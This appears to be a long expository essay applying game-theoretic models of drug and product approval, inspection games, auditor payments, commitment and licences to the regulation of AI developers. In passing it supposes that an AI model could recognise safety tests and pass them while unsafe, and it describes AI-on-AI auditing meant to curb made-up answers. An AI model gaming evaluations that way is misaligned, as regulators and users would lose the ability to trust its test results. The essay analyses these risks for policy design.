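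This model can also have two equilibria. In one, firms submit after an early success. In the other, the regulator would reject any early submission, so firms with strong products run a second experiment that the regulator does not need. The 2007 article does not choose between them. An earlier version, Carpenter and Ting's *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (2004), keeps the equilibrium with early submissions because the other lacks the dynamics that interested them. That is a reasonable way to focus a paper, but no reason to expect real regulators and firms to reach that equilibrium.

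Carpenter and Ting tested the pattern of wrong approvals on FDA-approved drugs. Nobody can observe a wrong approval directly, so they used two indirect measures. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious label changes that the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had recorded after approval. For 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, they checked whether at least one other highly developed country had later withdrawn the drug. They measured a firm's experience by the number of experimental drugs it had already developed.

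The reversal is the surprising part of the theory, and the evidence for it is stronger for drugs that took a long time to develop. For those drugs, further experience among the more experienced firms was associated with fewer errors. All four main estimates have this sign, although two are less than two standard errors from zero. In the withdrawal data, a typical difference in experience was associated with a fall of 9 percentage points in the error rate, which would remove 97% of the errors in that group and seems too large to take at face value. Under the theory, experience should have been associated with more errors when development was short. The estimates have the predicted sign, but the only statistically significant one comes from a sample of 18 drugs.

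These are correlations, and label changes or foreign withdrawals may reflect how closely doctors watched a drug as well as its quality. Still, the study suggests that a regulator's error rate depends on which firms choose to apply and when, as well as on how carefully it reviews them. If large AI laboratories can run safety tests more cheaply than small ones, then under the model the approvals to check most closely would be those of large laboratories after short testing and small ones after long testing.

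### When safety is a choice

Both of these games are about hidden types. The simplest model of hidden action, in which the regulator has to audit a developer to find out how much it spent on safety, is the *inspection game*. Suppose a developer gains 1 by skimping on safety and pays a fine of 4 if an audit catches it. An audit costs the regulator 0.5, and catching a skimper is worth 5 to it. The payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first in each cell:

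| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skimps | −3, 4.5 | 1, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The regulator and the developer can't both settle on a fixed action. If the regulator always audits, the developer complies and the audits waste money. If the regulator therefore stops auditing, the developer skimps, which makes audits worthwhile again. In equilibrium, each side acts unpredictably. The regulator audits 25% of the time (1/4), which makes the expected fine equal to the developer's gain of 1 from skimping and leaves the developer indifferent between skimping and complying. The developer skimps 10% of the time (0.5/5), which makes an audit's expected value equal to its cost and leaves the regulator indifferent about auditing.

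In this model, each player's behaviour depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the fine doubles to 8, audits fall from 25% to 12.5% and the developer still skimps 10% of the time. The usual argument for higher fines assumes a fixed audit rate. If audits stayed at 25%, a fine of 8 would stop all skimping, but as skimping became rarer, each audit would catch less, and the regulator would cut back until skimping was worthwhile again. Skimping falls only if audits become cheaper or catches more valuable; halving the cost of an audit or doubling the value of a catch would reduce it to 5%.

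The higher fine halves the cost of auditing. If a catch is worth 5 because it prevents harm, the regulator loses as much from missed catches as it saves on audits. If the 5 mainly reflects a gain to the agency's budget or reputation, society gets a real saving.

The result also depends on whether the regulator keeps the fine. Suppose a catch is worth 5 to the regulator, and 4 of that is the fine. Doubling the fine then raises the value of a catch to 9, and skimping falls from 10% to about 5.6%.

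### What people do in the laboratory

In experiments, higher fines deter people more than this calculation implies. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Leipzig in which 196 people played an inspection game for 30 rounds. Half of them could steal money from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the others. Some groups started with the low punishment and others with the high one. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The observed figures in the table are the ranges covering the middle half of the rounds in the two versions of the experiment.

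| | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low punishment | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| High punishment | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors cut back when the punishment rose, but by much less than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. Rauhut and Junker reproduced these figures with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. They argue that harsher punishment deters people because they do not fully think through how the other side will respond. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) reports the same result with the same number of participants, so it is probably another analysis of the same data, not a second confirmation. It adds that participants learned only slowly.

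In a later experiment with 200 people, Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, changed the inspectors' incentives instead. Theory predicts that better rewards for inspectors will reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft fell, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives and, contrary to the theory, to their own as well. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, studied a version of the game in which standard theory predicts that fines deter, and found that they did.

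Enforcers sometimes monitor more, rather than less, when penalties rise. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another member, the enforcer, chose and usually paid for. Enforcers chose more monitoring at higher penalties when a person had set the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Potential takers expected, on average, about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty, but they still took the money less often when the penalty was higher.

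Unlike in a standard inspection game, enforcers were paid nothing for catching offenders. Those who monitored more must have had other motives, such as concern for the charity or a sense that a high penalty meant the offence was serious. Public officials may well have similar motives. An agency that has just won the power to impose large fines might also audit more to use that power.

Together, the experiments give good reason to reject the strict prediction that higher fines have no effect on violations. They are less informative about how large the effect would be for AI companies. The participants played for small sums and had little time to learn, while a large developer can pay lawyers to study how often an agency audits and may behave more like the calculating player in the theory. A legislature that raises fines should expect some deterrence, but it should also check that the agency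 does not audit less in response.

The same problem arises when one AI model checks another during training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model answers questions and a second decides whether to audit the answers. In the mixed equilibrium, a harsher penalty for bad answers again reduces auditing and leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted both models' rewards as their behaviour changed, which reduced made-up answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. A regulator could likewise adjust its auditors' pay in response to changes in behaviour, though far less often.

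### Paying the auditors

Governments may rely on private auditors to check AI developers, and could motivate them by paying for each violation they find. In the inspection game, developers skimp less when auditors are paid more for catching them. But *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows that these payments can fail completely if companies know how good their auditor is before they decide how safe to be.

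In this model, AI companies race to build a new capability and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a poor one catches none, but the good one earns 1 unit less before any government payment. The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. The interesting cases are those where companies would neglect safety under a poor auditor, society would prefer them not to, and a good auditor would deter them.

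A payment for each catch is useless in these cases. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so it has nothing to catch and never collects the payment. Companies that face a poor auditor behave unsafely, and it catches nobody. Auditors therefore save themselves the investment, and a larger payment makes no difference because nobody earns it. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor a fee and taking it back if the auditor turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, the auditors' net earnings are:

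| | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Fee, returned after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The fee must exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 here. It must be larger still if poor auditors sometimes catch violations, because they then keep the fee more often. If they caught half of the violations, the fee would have to exceed about 1.33.

In the inspection game, paying auditors for catches reduces skimping because developers don't know whether an audit is coming. Some developers therefore take the risk, so auditors have violations to find. In *Both eyes open*, companies see the auditor's quality first, and good auditing prevents the violations that auditors would have been paid for catching. AI developers will often be in a similar position to these companies, since they can learn a great deal about an auditor's methods before and during the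 work. Surprise inspections would instead leave them unsure whether an audit is coming. Combining the fee with payments for catches doesn't help in the model, because the added payments only weaken the fee's effect.

The fee also has drawbacks. In simulations where auditors and companies gradually copy whatever has worked best, some auditors still let their standards slip once companies behave well. A generous fee also keeps auditors at work where the risk is low, slowing development that society would prefer to go ahead. Bova and colleagues find that a government that audited companies directly and equally well would prevent more unsafe behaviour but cause much more of this needless delay. If unsafe AI does enough damage to people outside the industry, the delay is no longer an important concern.

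The harder requirement is that the government must find out when an auditor has missed something. It could wait for accidents, but for catastrophic risks that would be too late, and losing a fee would be a trivial penalty for the auditor. Otherwise it must monitor developers itself, so it would still have to gather independent evidence even if it used private auditors.

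## Committing in advance to a standard of evidence

In the safety-report game, a regulator that judged each filer on what it believed at the time lost 0.9 per developer, the same as if it had blocked everyone. It can do better by committing to a rule before developers decide whether to file.

### What a binding rule is worth

An unsafe developer still needs at least a 20% chance of approval to justify losing 0.2 on a fake report. Suppose the regulator commits to allowing just under 20% of filers, picked by lottery. Unsafe developers then stop filing. Out of 1,000 developers, the 900 safe ones file, the regulator allows about 180 of them and blocks about 720, and no unsafe system gets through. The loss falls from 0.9 to about 0.72 per developer. The whole reduction comes from keeping out the nine unsafe systems that the regulator used to allow, each of which caused a loss of 20.

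No other approval rate does better. A lower rate blocks more safe systems for no gain. At a higher rate, every unsafe developer files, and when 10% of filers are unsafe, the regulator loses more with each filing it allows.

Commitment also makes it worthwhile to invest in reports that are harder to fake. Without commitment, raising the cost of a fake from 0.2 to 0.8 left the regulator's loss at 0.9. With commitment, the same increase lets the regulator allow just under 80% of filers and reduces its loss to about 0.18.

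The regulator may commit to the wrong approval rate. If it approves 19% of filers and faking safety actually costs 0.15, every unsafe developer files and the loss is 1.11, which is worse than blocking everyone. If faking safety costs 0.25, the regulator has been too strict, but its loss only rises from 0.68 to 0.73. A regulator that is unsure how much it costs to fake safety should therefore choose a lower approval rate than its best guess implies.

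Commitment helps a regulator much less when it has good evidence of its own. With the test that developers could not influence, which raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, the loss without commitment was 0.10. Promising to allow every filer that passes and block every filer that fails reduces the loss only to 0.09, because an unsafe developer won't give up 0.2 for a 10% chance of passing.

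### The temptation to break the rule

The lottery's success gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. Once only safe developers file, the regulator is blocking 720 systems that it knows are harmless, and allowing them all would reduce its loss that day to zero. But developers who expect it to give in will file fake reports, and the loss will return to 0.9. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best action when the time comes to carry it out.

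Concern for its reputation might make the regulator keep its promise. Suppose a new group of developers arrives each year, and they never trust the regulator again once it breaks the rule. By breaking it, the regulator gains 0.72 once and loses 0.18 in every later year. It will keep its promise if it gives each year at least 80% of the weight of the year before. If a fake costs 0.8, the regulator gains only 0.18 and loses 0.72 in every later year, so a weight of 20% is enough. Better evidence therefore makes the promise easier to keep as well as more valuable. Developers have to be able to check that the regulator followed the rule, so it must hold the lottery in public.

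An agency whose officials change every few years, or which is under political pressure, may need a law to hold it to its standard of evidence. A statute can set the standard, and courts can overturn approvals that don't meet it. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a developer that has won an undeserved approval won't. The law would have to give rivals or the public the right to sue.

A legislature is unlikely to defend a lottery that blocks four out of five safe systems. A demanding test also deters unsafe developers, but it is less arbitrary because safe developers usually pass. Officials would still be tempted to approve systems that fail, because when only safe developers apply, every failure is a false alarm. But refusing a system is easier to explain when it has failed a test.

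### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Regulators usually see a series of results, so a standard of evidence needs a rule for when to stop testing. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to a series when the probability p is expressed as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each new result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds, provided that the results are independent given the system's type.

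On this scale a prior of 10% is −2.20 and the threshold of 1/21 is −3.00. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 75% of unsafe systems and 25% of safe ones. Each alarm adds 1.10 to the log-odds and each pass subtracts 1.10, so a single pass lowers the regulator's log-odds from −2.20 to −3.30, a probability of 3.6%. That is below the threshold, so the regulator would allow the system if it had to decide then.

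The regulator may do better to test again. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s, and the solution is to set two thresholds for the log-odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator keeps testing while the log-odds are between the thresholds, allows the system if they reach the lower one, and blocks it if they reach the upper one. If each test adds 0.05 to the loss, the thresholds are −5.49 and 1.10. The regulator should then allow the system once passes outnumber alarms by three (a 0.4% probability of "unsafe") and block it once alarms outnumber passes by three (75%). This takes between five and six tests on average and brings the total loss, including the loss from testing, to 0.38. If each test adds 0.1, a lead of two is enough.

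Treating test results as independent is a strong assumption for AI. Running the same benchmark on the same model again mostly repeats the same errors, and a model that recognises tests may pass all of them even if it is unsafe. A regulator that added up such results would reach the lower line with far more confidence than the evidence justified.

A developer that can choose when to stop testing has another advantage. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing one trial by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes an approval protocol that removes this advantage. The regulator converts each trial's outcome into a score whose average is at most 1 if the product falls short of the standard. It multiplies the scores and approves the product as soon as the result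 reaches a threshold fixed in advance. If the threshold is 20, a substandard product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching it, however long the developer continues testing. The regulator also refunds part of the cost of testing if it approves the product. In simulations with public data on antibiotics, the protocol raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials of fixed length. The guarantee holds only if every trial is counted, and an AI developer can run tests in private and submit only the good ones, so the regulator would need developers to register each test before running it.

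### When the developer pays for the evidence

Wald's decision-maker both pays for the tests and decides. In approval regulation, the developer usually pays, and it wants approval whatever the tests show. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits Wald's problem between a developer and a regulator, neither of whom knows at first whether the product is good. The developer pays for research whose results everyone sees. It can give up at any time, and approval is final.

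They compare three arrangements. In the first, the developer can make a single application, which the regulator must accept or reject on the spot. In the second, the regulator can ask for more research whenever it likes. In the third, the regulator commits at the start to the evidence it will require.

A small example with the running figures shows how these differ. It uses the 75%/25% test and a 10% prior. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and each test lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1 and the regulator's by 0.005 through delay.

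| | Single application | No commitment | Regulator commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in passes needed for approval | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lead in alarms at which developer gives up | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe systems approved | 97.5% | 66.8% | 89.0% |
| Unsafe systems approved | 32.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Regulator's loss | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Developer's gain | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the developer can apply only once, it does so as soon as passes outnumber alarms by one, because the regulator would then rather accept than reject. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence does so until passes lead by five, since it bears little of the cost. The developer foresees this and gives up as soon as alarms are ahead, so a third of the safe systems never reach the market. If the regulator instead commits in advance to accepting a lead of four, the developer keeps testing through early bad luck, and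 both gain.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that when the regulator ignores the developer's costs and profits, the standard it commits to is never stricter than the one it would apply without commitment, and neither side is worse off. The regulator loses almost nothing directly by slightly relaxing the standard it would otherwise choose, because that standard was already its best choice, and it gains more from the developer's extra persistence.

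Once the developer has its lead of four, the regulator is therefore tempted to raise the standard by asking for another test, whereas in the lottery it was tempted to approve more systems than it had promised. A law that only prevents officials from lowering the standard would solve only half of the problem, because developers also need protection against a standard that rises after they have paid for the evidence.

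Commitment is not always best for society as a whole. Henry and Ottaviani find that the single application gives the highest total payoff, including the developer's, if research is expensive enough or delay reduces the payoffs enough. In the example, it is only slightly ahead. Compared with blocking everyone, the two players together gain 0.93 from the single application, 0.91 with commitment and 0.61 without. Halving the developer's cost per test reverses the order, with 1.23 for commitment and 1.04 for the single application. For AI systems that could do catastrophic harm, the case for the single application looks weak, because it releases about a third of the unsafe systems in the example and the cost of safety tests is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

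A regulator that counts the developer's costs may sometimes want to commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply. This happens when approval is so profitable that companies run trials with little chance of success, using up money and volunteers. The regulator can also refuse to let trials begin. In 2013, the FDA received 1,410 applications to start human trials. It put 8.9% of them on hold and later authorised about half of those.

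American drug law moved through roughly these three arrangements. Early in the twentieth century, companies could market a drug when they chose, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress let the agency set standards for each stage of testing before the research began.

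The model's split between who pays and who decides carries over well to AI, where developers run and pay for most safety tests, but its assumption that everyone sees the results does not. Henry and Ottaviani note that private results would lead to the same outcomes if the developer could prove what it found and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. If the regulator couldn't see that, a developer could hide failures by claiming to have tested less. The model also leaves out anything the developer knows before testing starts, the problem the lottery was meant to solve.

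### Approvals that the regulator can withdraw

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) extends the model so that evidence continues to arrive after release. The regulator now has a third line, and withdraws the product if the evidence becomes bad enough to reach that line. The regulator can also make the firm liable by charging it for as long as a harmful product stays on the market.

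The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all of it, full liability is enough, because the firm then faces the same gains and losses as society. If a little goes to others, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal lines where society would want them and use some liability to discourage excessive testing. If a lot goes to others, the firm tests too little even without liability, so the regulator should drop liability and make both lines more lenient to give the firm a reason to keep testing.

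Liability and withdrawal orders can remove a product at the same point but affect earlier research differently. Liability takes money from the firm while a bad product is on sale, which makes success less valuable, so the firm gives up on testing sooner. Henry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why liability matters more for aircraft than for drugs, whose benefits to public health go well beyond the manufacturer's profit.

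Whether AI is more like aircraft or drugs in this respect is an open question. Withdrawal, like other policies that rely on learning from use, suits gradual harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, better than catastrophic or irreversible ones. Even where withdrawal is possible, it may be expensive, and firms may not invest if they fear it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise not to re-examine an activity it has already approved.

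A regulator can also use early approval to reward a company for producing evidence. The FDA lets some drugs onto the market after preliminary trials if the company agrees to run a larger, confirmatory one. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) models the case where only the company knows what that trial will cost. The regulator can reward the company for running it by allowing sales to some or all patients in the meantime and by lowering the standard for final approval. In this model, when prices stay high after approval, the best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which companies accept if their trial costs are low enough.

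The lower pass mark requires commitment, because a regulator that could go back on its word after seeing the results would apply the usual standard. It is also the less valuable of the two rewards. For one typical drug in their calibration, the regulator's expected payoff is $187 million with neither reward, $231 million with the lower pass mark alone, and $270 million with early sales, whether or not it adds the lower pass mark. Some of the drugs sold early will fail. The FDA withdrew 22% of those it had conditionally approved between 2013 and 2017, which Xu and colleagues consider consistent with good policy.

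An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a system to a limited set of customers in return for further testing. But the drug model assumes that earlier trials have revealed a drug's toxicity, so the main uncertainty is whether it works. Patients may pay for a useless drug, but the regulator can limit how many do. With an advanced AI system, the uncertainty is about how harmful it is, and limiting the number of customers may not limit the harm.

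### Who looks for harm before release

In the cases so far, the developer has tested because it could not get approval otherwise. Where a company can release a product without permission, a rule about fines and bans has to give it a reason to test. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The more the firm devotes to investigation, the less likely the product is to succeed. They mention OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

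In the model, the regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can investigate within a budget, ban the product, or, if it has proof of harm, fine the firm up to its whole profit. It cares about consumers but not the firm's profits, so it tends to be too cautious. A legislature can correct this by deciding the level of fines, the investigation budget, and whether the regulator may ban a product without proof of harm.

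Figueroa and colleagues find that any such correction that leads the regulator to make the right decisions also leaves the firm with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the right decision when nobody knows the actual harm is to leave the product on sale, so discovering the harm can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the right decision is a ban, which the firm could avoid by establishing how harmful the product is. But the regulator has the right motive to investigate only if fines take the firm's whole profit, so the firm gains nothing by avoiding the ban.

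The legislature has to accept some bad decisions later to get the firm to investigate early. It should let the regulator ban products without proof and keep fines low enough that a firm which reports what it finds still makes money. In a numerical example, the product is worth 2, divided equally between consumers and the firm. Early investigation isn't worth the bad decisions when expected harm is 1.49 or less. It is worth them when expected harm is at least 1.65, and the firm then spends at least 38% of its resources on investigating. The legislature must set the fines itself, because a regulator that cares only about consumers would later prefer to take all of the firm's profit.

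Competition can destroy this incentive. In another example, a firm without rivals puts 47.5% of its resources into looking for harm. When there are two firms and the one that spends more on development nearly always wins the market, neither looks for harm. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, each firm puts in about 29%, and the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is 50%, slightly higher than for the single firm. Leading AI companies are probably more like the two firms that don't look than the two that do, since they compete mainly on what their models can do.

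Two assumptions limit the lesson for AI. First, the model covers products such as asbestos that a firm cannot easily change after discovering the harm. An AI developer can often retrain its system or add safeguards, which gives it another reason to investigate. Second, the model assumes that all findings are public. Figueroa and colleagues expect that a regulator would be more suspicious of firms that could hide findings, which could strengthen or weaken those firms' motive to investigate.

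### A published line as a target

A rule that binds the regulator must be clear enough for others to tell when the regulator has broken it, but that clarity also helps developers do just enough to comply. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tests this objection by simulation. In each run, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to openly breaking them, over 240 periods. They learn by trial and error and by copying profitable rivals. The paper simulates each of five kinds of regulation 30 times and measures the last 30% of each run. The second column shows the share of firms whose true conduct was just inside the legal limit.

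| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed rules | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules, updated after harm or clustering | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules, updated by a learning algorithm | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Precise rules with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Precise rules led to more clustering and more harm than vague ones. Updating them reduced the harm somewhat but had no clear effect on clustering, because firms moved to the new limit. The learning algorithm did better but changed the rules constantly, which would defeat the purpose of commitment. Among the precise rules, those with anti-gaming measures did best, and they did not increase the expected number of audits. These measures made audits less predictable and triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm, even if the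 firm formally complied.

These figures are weak evidence of how large the real effect would be, because He chose the costs and harms of each strategy instead of estimating them from an industry. The precise rules also differ from the vague ones in more than clarity, because the simulation has firms adjust faster and copy one another more under precise rules, and has loopholes do more harm. When He made only the enforcement signal more precise, 37.6% of firms clustered near the limit and harm was 0.179, close to the results for vague rules. The simulation is therefore a reason to worry about how firms respond to a clear rule, but it doesn't show that clarity alone does much damage.

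If the limit is in the right place and the test measures the true safety margin, a developer that just meets the limit is safe enough, so clustering near it is not necessarily a failure. The harm comes from developers that pass the test without having the margin. Keeping the standard secret would not solve this, and it would remove the deterrent, since unsafe developers stay away from the lottery only because they know the odds. A regulator can instead publish the standard and keep the test questions secret, depositing them with an outside body before anyone applies so that neither side can change them later.

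When He removed the anti-gaming measures one at a time, the harm index rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the checks for actual harm, but only to 0.179 when audits became predictable again. The checks for actual harm were thus more useful, but they work only after some harm has occurred. For catastrophic risks, a regulator would have to rely on near misses and smaller incidents, which developers are often the first to learn about.

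## Making the developer reveal what it knows

A regulator that cannot see a developer's safety margin can sometimes offer choices that make the developer act on what it knows. In the lottery, for example, unsafe developers chose to stay out. Supporters of this approach think regulators should spend less effort estimating how many developers are unsafe and more on designing options that safe and unsafe developers respond to differently.

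### Choices that sort developers

Economists call this *screening*. The developer in the first section bears a fortieth of any harm, so release is worth 1 to it if its system is safe but only 0.5 if the system is unsafe. If the regulator charges 0.6 for permission to release, the developer will release a safe system, because it still gains 0.4, but not an unsafe one, because it would lose 0.1.

The regulator doesn't need to know what share of developers are unsafe, because the fee works whether it is 1% or 50%. It does need to know roughly what release is worth to the developer. If the developer earned 2 from release, an unsafe one would still gain 0.9 after paying the fee. The regulator can estimate the value of release at least partly from company accounts.

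A set of options is *incentive compatible* if each type does at least as well by choosing the option meant for it as by choosing any other. Here, that requires a fee between 0.5 and 1. The *revelation principle*, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson established in the 1970s, makes such options easier to look for. Whatever a regulator can achieve with any combination of forms, fees, tests and hearings, it can also achieve by asking the developer for its type and giving it no reason to lie. Suppose that under some procedure safe developers do best by acting one way and unsafe developers by acting another. The regulator could instead ask the developer for its type and then act on its behalf as that type would have acted. Lying would only get the developer the result of acting like the other type, which it could have done under the original procedure but had no reason to. This argument depends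 on the regulator keeping its word about how it will use the answer.

The principle is most useful for showing what is impossible. Suppose the developer bears none of the harm, so that release is worth 1 to both types. Both types then rank every combination of fees and approval chances the same way. No questionnaire can give them different reasons to answer, so by the principle no more complex procedure can either. To sort developers, the regulator needs something that affects the two types differently, such as liability, a cost of faking evidence, or a test that unsafe systems are more likely to fail.

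### What a licence may be worth

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a test can make a company reveal what it knows. In its example, a drug company knows whether its drug works and can pay $10 million for a trial, in which 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the trial is just as accurate, but the same company expects to gain $40 million after paying for it, so it runs the trial. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all were tested, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

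The regulator can restore the deterrent by making the test stricter. If only 0.5% of ineffective drugs pass, their makers lose money on average even when approval is worth $1 billion. But in a trial of the same size, the share of effective drugs that pass would fall from 80% to about 46%, assuming normally distributed results. The regulator can instead keep the 5% test and cap the profit at $200 million, so that the maker of an ineffective drug can at best break even on average.

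Bates and colleagues generalise this to licences whose permitted profit varies with the evidence. A company with an ineffective drug stays out if its average permitted profit is no more than the cost of the trial. Without assuming anything about how many drugs are effective, they show that such licences give the regulator the best result it can guarantee, whatever the mix of applicants. The deterrent also works on companies that dislike risk, but some with effective drugs may stay out too.

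An AI regulator could use the same calculation. Suppose a provider pays 1 to enter the market, runs 30 independent tests, and gets a licence worth R only if none of them shows a failure. The regulator considers a provider non-compliant if its system fails at least 10% of the time. A system that fails exactly 10% of the time passes all 30 tests with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. If R is 1/0.9³⁰, about 23.6, the expected return for that system's provider equals the entry cost.

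| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 30 tests | Expected gain from entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 16.4 |
| 5% | 21% | 4.1 |
| 9% | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4.2% | 0 |
| 12% | 2.2% | −0.5 |
| 20% | 0.1% | −1.0 |

Providers with failure rates of 10% or more have nothing to gain and stay out (assuming that those who would only break even don't enter), while all the others enter. The regulator doesn't need to estimate how many providers are bad. A mistake about R does limited damage. If the licence is actually worth 50, providers with failure rates up to 12.2% enter, and if it is worth 10, those above 7.4% stay out.

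Compliant providers apply, but most are rejected. One with a failure rate of 5% gets its licence only about one time in five. The regulator can reject fewer of them by running more tests. If it runs 300 and allows up to 21 failures, a provider with a 10% failure rate still passes only about 5% of the time, but one with a 5% failure rate passes about 95% of the time.

For the largest AI developers, approval may be so profitable that the cost of a test doesn't deter them from submitting an unsafe system. If an evaluation costs $10 million and approval is worth $10 billion, submitting an unsafe system is worthwhile unless its chance of passing is below 0.1%. Few safety tests are likely to be that reliable against a model that can recognise them. Adding an entry fee of $490 million would raise the threshold to 5%.

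### How mixing two bad models defeats a rule

Singh and colleagues build on this idea by asking which requirements a regulator can enforce through licences. They define a provider's type as its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each result the regulator might observe. They prove that a set of licences can attract every compliant provider and deter every non-compliant one if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set.

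The expected payment from a licence is an average, so if a provider tosses a coin to decide which of two models the regulator will see, its expected payment is halfway between what the two models would earn. If neither model could recover the entry cost, the mixture can't either. The distributions that licences deter therefore always form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member. If a rule counts a mixture of two non-compliant distributions as compliant, no set of licences can match it.

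"Closed" means the set includes its boundary. In the licence example, a failure rate of exactly 10% is non-compliant. If it were compliant, the regulator would have to attract a provider at 10% while deterring any provider above 10%, however slightly, which is impossible when expected payments change smoothly with the failure rate. The proof in the other direction is geometric. If a compliant distribution lies outside a closed, convex set, a flat surface can separate the two, and the slope of that surface determines the payment for each result.

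Suppose a rule requires a system to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 90% of those about hacking.

| | Biology | Hacking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 84% | Fails |
| Model B | 84% | 98% | Fails |
| Either one, at random | 91% | 91% | Passes |

The regulator could refuse to license the mixture, but it would then have to refuse an honest provider whose single model produces the same evidence. Whether the mixture is evasion depends on how people misuse the system. The mixture is as safe as the honest provider's model if each attacker gets one try, but less safe if attackers can tell which model is answering and wait for the weaker one.

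Checklists in general have this problem. A provider is non-compliant if it fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce each item separately but not all of them together. Rules about the worst-treated group of users have the same problem.

Singh and colleagues suggest two options. The first is to treat every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant, which excludes bad providers but also some good ones. In this example, the two refusal rates would have to add up to more than 190%, so a model that refuses 94% of both kinds of request would fail. The second is to replace the checklist with a weighted average, which licences can enforce. But with equal weights and a 90% pass mark, a model that refuses every biology request and only 81% of hacking requests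 would pass. The first option seems better for catastrophic risks, where strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

In one experiment, providers had to classify photographs of birds. In the training photographs, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model trained in the usual way often relied on the background. One provider used such a model, and another trained its model to do well on the hardest kinds of photograph. Each paid an entry fee of 15 for a licence that could grow to 250 as test results came in. The second provider's licence reached the maximum, while the first provider never recovered its fee.

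### When developers honestly disagree about the risk

Screening assumes that the developer knows how harmful its system is and would like to hide it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) instead study a case in which nobody knows how harmful a system is, but developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Only the developer knows how optimistic it is. The developer and the regulator sincerely disagree, which the common-prior assumption rules out.

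The standard remedy for harm to others is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to that harm. Collecting the tax after the harm occurs works if the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay little and releases too readily. The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But developers also decide how widely to test a system, and an optimist overestimates what it will gain from the results. The right tax on testing therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. If the regulator asks about them, the developer will claim to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay less.

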